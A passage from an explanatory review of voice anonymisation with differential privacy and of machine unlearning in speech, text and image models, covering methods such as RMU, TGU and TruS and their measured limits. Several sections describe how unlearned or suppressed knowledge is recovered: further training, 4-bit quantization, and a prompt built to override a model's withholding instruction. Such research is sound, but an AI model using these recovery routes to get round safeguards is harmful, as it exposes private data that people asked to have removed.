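Computer scientists call this the *exponential mechanism*. Similarity runs from −1 to 1, so the most similar donor has at most *e^(ε/2)* times the weight of the least similar. Switching to another speaker can change any donor's weight by up to that factor, and the sum of all the weights by up to the same factor in the opposite direction. A donor's probability therefore changes by at most a factor of *e^ε*, as local DP requires.

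The table assumes the most revealing case, in which one donor sounds exactly like the speaker and the other 526 are as different as possible.

| *ε* | Ratio of the weights | Chance of picking the matching donor | Lowest EER the guarantee allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.3% | 27% |
| 8 | 55 | 9% | 0.03% |
| 50 | 72 billion | Almost 100% | Almost 0 |

At an *ε* of 1, the choice is nearly random. A completely random choice has an *ε* of 0 and reveals nothing about the speaker's voice, so the only reason to use a higher value is to get a donor who sounds more like the speaker. Using 100,000 blends of donor voices, the team measured an average similarity between speaker and replacement of 0.004 for a random choice, 0.216 at an *ε* of 10, and 0.665 at 50. They did not test privacy with those blends, and with the 527 real donors the choice stayed close to random up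 to an *ε* of about 100. The experiments therefore provide no evidence that a replacement voice can both resemble the speaker and hide the speaker's identity.

In the attacks on the real pool, the EER stayed near 50% up to an *ε* of about 100, where the formal guarantee allows almost any error rate. What happened at higher values depended on how often the software chose a donor:

- With a new donor for every recording, the EER fell to about 26% when the sentences matched and about 36% when they differed. The software kept returning to the same few donors for each speaker, which made that speaker's recordings easier to link.
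- With one donor for all of a speaker's recordings, the EER stayed near 50% throughout.

In both cases, the attacker identified only about 1% of true matches at a 1% false positive rate, so there was no sign of a minority who were easy to identify. Speech quality also held up, with transcription error rates of 4% to 8%.

If each of a speaker's recordings gets a new donor, the privacy losses add up, so ten recordings with an *ε* of 1 each have a total *ε* of 10. Using one donor for all of a speaker's recordings avoids this, but it requires a reliable label for each speaker and a secret table that links speakers to donors. It also lets listeners tell which recordings come from the same person, so a recording that contains the speaker's name can reveal who is speaking in the others.

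The single-donor result is surprising at the highest values of *ε*. At an *ε* of 2,500, the software should strongly favour the few donors closest to the speaker, so an attacker who ran it on the suspect's recordings should often get one of the same donors. The EER of about 50% suggests that the attack failed to exploit this. The attacker also used a recogniser trained on ordinary speech. In the VoicePrivacy contests, retraining the recogniser on disguised speech made attacks much stronger, although here the recogniser would have fewer cues to the speaker's identity because the generator creates the pitch and rhythm afresh.

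A larger pool of donors made attacks harder but did not change the guarantee. With a new donor for each recording, an *ε* of 2,500 and five recordings of the suspect, the EER rose from 31.3% with 50 donors to 41.9% with 250. The guarantee holds only if every speaker has the same pool. Restricting women to female donors, for example, would reveal the speaker's gender and break the guarantee.

### A guarantee that the measurements contradict

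In *DP-VOXLET*, Ngong, D'Iorio and colleagues (2026) made noise more practical by first compressing the embedding. They trained one network to compress embeddings and another to rebuild them, and added the noise between the two steps. The rebuilt embedding usually represents a plausible voice. Unlike Tsaprazlis and colleagues' software, their system keeps the original speech sounds and intonation. Transcription errors stayed at or below 3.5%.

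The guarantee uses a number *μ* instead of *ε*. Telling two speakers apart should be at least as hard as telling which of two bell curves a value came from, when their centres are *μ* standard deviations apart. The lowest possible EER is then the share of a bell curve that lies more than *μ/2* standard deviations above its centre.

That minimum may be too high. The paper clips embeddings to length *U* and sets the noise as if two of them could be at most *U* apart, but two that point in opposite directions can be *2U* apart, which would double *μ*. The table gives the minimum for both values of *μ*, alongside the EER that Ngong and colleagues measured with a recogniser trained on disguised speech.

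| Stated *μ* | Minimum EER as stated | Minimum EER if *μ* doubles | Measured EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 34.0% |
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 37.3% |
| 0.5 | 40.1% | 30.9% | 36.8% |
| 0.2 | 46.0% | 42.1% | 39.2% |
| 0.1 | 48.0% | 46.0% | 41.2% |

In the last two rows, the attacker did better than even the corrected guarantee should allow, most likely because the proof assumes that the speech sounds carry no information about the speaker. If they do, extra noise on the embedding cannot hide who is speaking. Ngong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the assumption, and Shamsabadi and colleagues' 97% accuracy is strong evidence against it for the features they tested.

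The measured protection is still good by the standards of the 2024 VoicePrivacy contest. Ngong and colleagues also report a large improvement over Shamsabadi and colleagues. They put the earlier system's EER at less than 20%, but the earlier paper reports 30%. Tsaprazlis and colleagues' EER of about 50% is not directly comparable with either group's results, because their attacker was weaker and their software discards the speaker's pitch and timing.

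### The words and the donors

Both of the 2026 systems leave the words unchanged, so a transcript may still identify the speaker. Tsaprazlis and colleagues' attacker never read the transcript, so their error rates do not include this risk. Adding noise to the features that represent speech sounds, as Shamsabadi and colleagues' system does, can hide an accent or a habit of pronunciation, but it does not change the words.

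The donors have no guarantee against impersonation, and the software may use the voices of only a few of them. At high values of *ε*, when Tsaprazlis and colleagues' software chose a new donor for each recording, it used only 18 of the 527 donors. Tsaprazlis and colleagues recommend synthetic voices where a donor's licence does not cover this use. That would protect the donors, provided the synthetic voices do not closely resemble real people's. DP-VOXLET creates new voices instead of using donors' voices, but Ngong and colleagues did not test whether any of them sounded like the Common Voice speakers whose embeddings trained the system.

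## What unlearning removes and what it leaves

Developers have to apply differential privacy while they train a model, but they can attempt *unlearning* afterwards. Unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if chosen data, or a chosen person, had not been part of its training. There would be nothing to unlearn if mixing many people's data erased each person from the model.

Much of the interest in unlearning comes from the "right to be forgotten" in European data protection law, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is still unsettled how far this right applies to trained models.

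### Exact and approximate unlearning

*Exact unlearning* usually means training a new model from scratch without the person's data, so that the data has no influence on the new weights. Retraining a large model is extremely expensive, and thousands of people may ask for deletion at different times. Some methods organise the original training so that a deletion requires repeating only part of it. But developers have to choose such a method before training starts, so it can't help with models already trained another way.

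*Approximate unlearning* adjusts the existing weights. The developer supplies a *forget set* of examples to unlearn and a *retain set* of examples on which the model should perform as before. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe three common methods, each of which minimises the sum of two terms:

| Method | What training minimises | Intended effect on the forget set |
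|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | *−L_forget + L_retain* | The correct text becomes less probable |
| Maximum entropy | *L_uniform + L_retain* | Every possible next token becomes equally probable |
| RMU | *L_misdirect + L_preserve* | The model's activations move in a random direction |

*Activations* are the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. In each method, the second term keeps the model's behaviour or activations on the retain set close to what they should be.

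Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set by raising the loss instead of lowering it. Suppose a model gives the next digit of someone's phone number a probability of 0.5, which is a loss of about 0.7. Unlearning might lower the probability to 0.01, which raises the loss to 4.6. The loss has no upper limit, so unlearning can keep raising it until the model writes nonsense. Maximum entropy has a stopping point, because predictions cannot become less certain once every token is equally likely.

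Researchers usually judge success by questioning the model about the forget set, or by comparing its answers with those of a retrained model. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, propose a stricter standard. If *Y* is the answer to a question and *U(θ)* stands for the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if

*I(U(θ), Y) = 0*

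Here *I* is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about the other. If the answer is a person's birth year, for example, the unlearned weights should not predictably differ from what they would have been if the person had been born a year later. Deeb and Roger estimate how far a model falls short of this standard by trying to recover the information.

### Why retraining does not protect a voice

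Exact unlearning is the usual standard for judging other unlearning methods, but it barely reduces a zero-shot model's ability to clone the voices removed. Kim and colleagues removed ten speakers from their collection of about 7,000 and retrained their version of VoiceBox from scratch. Given a three-second sample of one of the ten, the retrained model still cloned the voice with an average speaker similarity (SIM) of 0.687, compared with 0.708 for the original model.

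The small drop may still matter for detection. Cai and colleagues' test relies on the model's slight advantage for speakers in its training data. Retraining would remove that advantage but leave the model able to imitate them.

Kim and colleagues therefore set a different goal. Given a sample of a forgotten speaker, the model should speak the requested words clearly in some other voice, and the voice should vary. If the model always raised the speaker's pitch by the same amount, for example, a user could lower it again. Their method, *Teacher-Guided Unlearning* (TGU), works as follows:

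1. The developer copies the trained model. The original, called the teacher, stays unchanged.
2. The teacher receives the transcript of a forgotten speaker's recording but no voice sample. It reads the text in a voice that depends on random starting noise.
3. The copy receives the same transcript along with the forgotten speaker's recording, and learns to produce the teacher's speech instead of the speaker's.
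4. For everyone else, the copy continues its ordinary training, in which it fills gaps in a recording in the speaker's own voice.

The teacher is needed because the copy has to learn from speech with the same words and timing in a different voice, and real recordings of two people never match so exactly. The total loss is

*L = λL_retain + (1 − λ)L_forget*

with *λ* set to 0.2. Forgotten speakers supply about a fifth of the examples. Unlearning ten speakers took 145,000 training steps, compared with 500,000 for the original model, so it is cheaper than retraining but far from free.

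The table compares TGU with other methods. The other speakers were also outside the training data, so their scores show whether the model can still clone new voices.

| Method | SIM, forgotten speakers | SIM, other speakers | Words wrong, forgotten speakers | Randomness score, forgotten speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 | 2.1% | 0.846 |
| Retraining without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 | 2.2% | 0.846 |
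| Further training without the ten | 0.675 | 0.658 | 2.3% | 0.853 |
| Reversing the loss | 0.402 | 0.437 | 5.0% | 0.842 |
| Moving away from the original's output | 0.179 | 0.408 | 47.2% | 0.810 |
| TGU | 0.169 | 0.631 | 2.4% | 0.871 |

With TGU, the forgotten speakers' SIM fell to a level typical of two unrelated people, while the model cloned other voices almost as well as before. Listeners' ratings of how similar the output sounded to a forgotten speaker also fell, from 4.44 to 1.28 on a scale from 1 to 5. Low SIM alone does not show that unlearning worked, because the method that moved away from the original model's output lowered SIM largely by producing unintelligible speech.

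The randomness score compares the unlearned model's voice with the voice the teacher uses when it has no sample. A program turns the two speaker embeddings into probability distributions and measures their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions:

*score = 1 − average divergence*

A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the model chooses voices as randomly as the teacher does. But the original model, which copies each speaker faithfully, already scores 0.846, and TGU scores only 0.871. The SIM scores and listeners' ratings are much better evidence that TGU works.

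### A model has to recognise the people it refuses to imitate

After TGU, a model can still clone people who sound like a forgotten speaker. Kim and colleagues tested this on samples from other people whose SIM to a forgotten speaker exceeded 0.40. The model cloned their voices with an average SIM of 0.622, compared with 0.637 for the original model.

To treat these people differently, the model must distinguish them from the forgotten speakers, so its weights need to hold information about the people who asked to be forgotten. TGU can also block someone who was never in the training data. In a test with voices from another collection, SIM fell from 0.678 to 0.186. But the developer has to train on that person's recordings to do this, which makes the person a contributor.

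Kim and colleagues also tried to undo TGU by training the model further on the forgotten speakers. With 15 minutes of speech from each, those speakers' SIM rose to 0.735, but SIM for other speakers fell to 0.303. They compare this to building an ordinary speech model for particular people, which someone with that much audio could do anyway. With one minute from each, the forgotten speakers' SIM stayed at 0.162. They did not report whether training on some of the forgotten speakers would bring back the voices of the rest, the kind of test Deeb and Roger use for text.

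### Blocking a voice at the time of use

Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, leave the weights alone and change the model's activations while it is speaking. Their method, TruS, needs one recording of the person and no training. It first averages a speech model's activations over 30 ordinary speakers. When a user supplies a sample of someone who has opted out, it finds the direction *s* in which that person's activations *x* differ from the average, then reduces them in that direction:

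*x′ = x − α(x · s)s*

The direction *s* has length 1, so *x · s* measures how far the activations point towards the speaker. Setting *α* to 1 would reduce this value to zero. The researchers use 1.2, which overshoots slightly, so a value of 5 becomes −1. TruS makes the change only in the layers and steps where the speaker differs most from the average, to preserve the words and emotion.

On the speech model F5-TTS, TruS lowered speaker similarity (SIM) from 0.657 to 0.477 for ten people in the training data, and from 0.668 to 0.488 for ten people outside it. The lowered scores are still above those typical of two different speakers, though below those typical of the same speaker, so some likeness probably remains. For the people outside the training data, transcription software got 3.3% of words wrong, up from 2.0%.

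Lee, Shin and Lee also ran TGU on F5-TTS. It lowered the forgotten speakers' SIM only to 0.510, far from the 0.169 that Kim and colleagues reported on VoiceBox, and other speakers' SIM fell from 0.678 to 0.549. Training took 430 hours on two graphics processors. The researchers were testing a competing method and may not have found its best settings, but the result suggests that TGU's success on one model may not carry over to another. (They also write that TGU cannot handle people outside the training data, although Kim and colleagues report that it can.)

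The comparison assumes that TruS is always applied to the right speakers. For people who have not opted out, the paper repeats the original model's scores, because TruS would leave their voices unchanged. A real service would have to decide whether each sample came from someone on the opt-out list, and the paper gives no error rate for that decision. The service would clone the voice of anyone it failed to match, and a false match would prevent a customer with a similar voice from using their own. It would also have to store a voice embedding for everyone who opted out.

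### Removing one biography among many

For text, the Hubble models offer a demanding test of whether unlearning can remove some people's details without affecting others. Wei and colleagues took invented biographies that had each appeared 256 times in the training text of their 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. They applied three unlearning methods, including RMU, to half of these biographies. They tested the model on that half, on the half it was supposed to keep, and on biographies it had never seen.

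Ideally, the model would contain no more information about the unlearned people than a model that had never trained on them, and would perform as well as before on everyone else. None of the methods achieved this. All of them reduced the model's performance on the unlearned biographies, but also on the other two groups. The same happened with passages from little-known books. Using the biographies to be kept as the retain set, instead of Wikipedia text, did not solve the problem.

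Wei and colleagues suggest that the methods weaken the model's knowledge of a whole kind of text instead of the selected examples. The biographies are a hard case because they all follow the same template. Still, one person's deletion request could make a model less accurate about other people whose pages look similar, such as doctors on a hospital's website.

A model may also be able to deduce a fact after unlearning it. If unlearning removes the link between a person and their grandmother, but leaves the links from the person to their mother and from the mother to her own mother, the model can still work out who the grandmother is. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) finds that thoroughly removing a single family relationship can require removing more than ten facts. Across four language models, none of the four methods tested removed at least 80% of the necessary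 facts while keeping at least 80% accuracy on the rest.

*What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* (2026) points out that in models that process both text and pictures, deleting a person's occupation does little if the model can still connect their face, name and relatives. It therefore recommends targeting the links between a person and the facts about them. Its benchmark measures the problem using invented people but doesn't solve it.

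### Knowledge that returns after further training

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts or only stops a model from stating them. They applied three unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B, using facts that reveal little about one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then trained the model on four-fifths of the unlearned facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. If unlearning had removed those facts, training on the others should not have brought them back.

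Their measure is

*recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model*

with both models tested after the same further training. For facts from the model's original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, provided the unlearning had not badly damaged the model's other abilities. The questions were multiple-choice, so a model without the facts would also get some right by guessing, but guessing alone could not account for rates this high.

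The results were more encouraging for the birth years of invented people, which the researchers taught the model by fine-tuning and then unlearned. With two of the three methods, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years scored up to 31.2% after the same further training, so little of the information may have come back. With the third method, RMU, the recovery rate was still high.

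Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse than those made by the original training. If so, experiments that fine-tune a model on invented people and then unlearn them overstate how well unlearning would work for someone whose details were in the original training data. Deeb and Roger also made a model hide some people's birth years while it kept answering questions about others. Accuracy on the hidden years fell to 35%, then returned to 83% after further training.

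*On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) cautions against applying results about general knowledge to private details. Historical and scientific facts often support each other, but nobody can infer one person's social insurance number from another's. It is therefore unclear how well the 88% figure describes the risk for an address or identity number in a model's original training data.

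A low score on one test of unlearning can also be misleading. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured how much information about forgotten data remained in models' internal representations. For one model, RMU left 0.08 bits, the least of five methods. The worst method left 0.41 bits, and retraining left 0.002. Yet Deeb and Roger recovered forgotten birth years most easily after unlearning with RMU. They warn that tests of a model's activations can miss information still in its weights.

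A model that behaves as if it had never seen some data may still retain information from it. Lee, Foote and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical on text in both languages. When they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. Comparing an unlearned model's answers with a retrained model's would not have revealed this difference.

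### Knowledge that returns after compression

Knowledge that a model has unlearned can return even if nobody attacks the model. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits, which is called *quantization*, to make it cheaper to run. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) examined unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness. On average, the unlearned models retained 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to forget before quantization, and 83% after quantization to 4 bits per weight.

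This happens because unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, as *QUAIL* (2026) explains. With 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values. Suppose these values are 0.1 apart and unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.53. Both round to 0.5, so compression cancels the change. *QUAIL* reports that with standard methods, more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same value before and after unlearning.

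Newer methods resist compression better. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports scores for how much of the forgotten text a model could still repeat and how many questions about that text it could answer. On news articles, 4-bit compression raised the repetition score from 1.1 to 5.8 and the knowledge score from 19.4 to 28.8, so some knowledge returned. On books, neither score rose. With the method in *KUDA* (2026), forgetting mostly survived compression, although the compressed models became somewhat less useful. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) reports a substantial improvement from perturbing only about 0.1% of a model's parameters.

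### The cost of more thorough unlearning

Making unlearning withstand further training takes more compute. Lee, Foote and colleagues found that it helps to train a new model, from random weights, to imitate the unlearned one, a method called *distillation*. The new model learns the behaviour the old one displays, but not the knowledge it no longer displays. In their experiments, some distilled models relearned the forgotten material almost as slowly as models that had never seen it.

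To save computing power, the team also tried damaging the unlearned model's weights partially and then repairing them by distillation:

*damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + αβ × random noise*

At *α* = 0 the weights stay as they were, and at *α* = 1 only noise remains, with *β* setting its size. More damage made the forgotten material harder to relearn but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method resisted further training as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computing power. It required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

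That result came from removing Korean or arithmetic from small models. When the method was used to remove hazardous knowledge from Gemma 2 2B, it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had similar trade-offs. The team attributes the drop to repairing the model with too little text, only 0.015% of the amount used in its original training. None of the experiments removed a single person's data. For one deletion request, a method that needs 60% to 80% of the compute of retraining is little better than retraining, although a developer could handle many requests together.

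### Faces, characters and styles

An image generator can also produce something its developer left out of the training data. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, a generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, but did include personal photographs in which the character appears. When asked for "Mickey Mouse", the model drew a recognisable version. This example shows that leaving out an artist's own pictures may not be enough, but one example can't show how often that happens. A cartoon character is also easier to recognise than most faces or painting styles.

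To remove a person's face from a model, a developer first has to decide which pictures to delete. Bogen and colleagues ask whether the deletion should cover family photographs, or pictures in which the person is only in the background. A search under one spelling of a name can also miss most of the pictures, as it would for Thandiwe Newton. The remaining pictures could still exceed the imitation threshold of a few hundred.

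But if someone has 800 pictures, deleting most of them could bring the number below that threshold. Retraining may therefore protect a face from imitation by name much better than it protects a voice from cloning, at least until a user trains the model further on new pictures of the person.

A style is harder to delete because it is not a particular item in the training data. Removing a painter's works leaves the works of the painter's followers, and removing everything similar would affect artists who never asked for it. Suppressing the output has the same problem. Bogen and colleagues point out that a method that blocks copies of one picture of Mickey Mouse may not block copies of another, and that a method broad enough to block all of them may also block other cartoon mice.

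### Whether suppression is enough

Bogen and colleagues argue that removing data from a model and suppressing its output are different goals, and that achieving one does not achieve the other. A model trained without someone's medical records might still guess their illness from an age and address the user supplies, if it has learned about similar people. Conversely, a filter can stop a chatbot from giving out a phone number that remains in its weights.

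Whether it matters more to remove a person's data from a model or to block certain outputs depends on the person's complaint. A filter does little for someone who objects to a company training on their diary without consent. If the person fears voice cloning, retraining the model is of little help. The two goals can conflict, because a filter may need to keep a copy of the information it is supposed to block.

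Suppression may still be good enough in practice. *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, calls it "a more pragmatic alternative" because true removal often means changing every weight, can make the model less useful and is hard to guarantee. Suppression is sometimes legally sufficient too. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the European Union's highest court, under which Google had to hide certain results from people searching in the EU but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Deeb and Roger accept that making information hard enough to reach might be sufficient for safety, but they consider this difficult to verify.

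This reply is strongest when the provider keeps the model on its own servers, because users then cannot retrain the weights or switch off a safeguard such as TruS. But they may still get around the suppression with prompts. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) reports recovering some supposedly forgotten knowledge without changing the model. Providers that let customers fine-tune their models have less control, since further training can bring out text that a model memorized earlier.

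Suppressed output is much easier to recover with a prompt when the provider only instructs the model to withhold it than when the provider trains the model to do so. In *DUET* (2026), a model normally scored 40.0 on questions about Harry Potter. An instruction to withhold the answers lowered the score to 4.5, but a prompt designed to override the instruction raised it to 37.6. When the researchers instead trained the model to behave as if it had received the instruction, it scored 6.0, and the same prompt raised the score only to 7.3.

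Suppression offers much less protection once a provider releases the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can train it further or leave out the filter, and the provider can't recall the copies. Even a provider that keeps the weights private can protect people only from its own model. If it blocks someone's voice, any other system that can clone voices from a short sample can still copy it.
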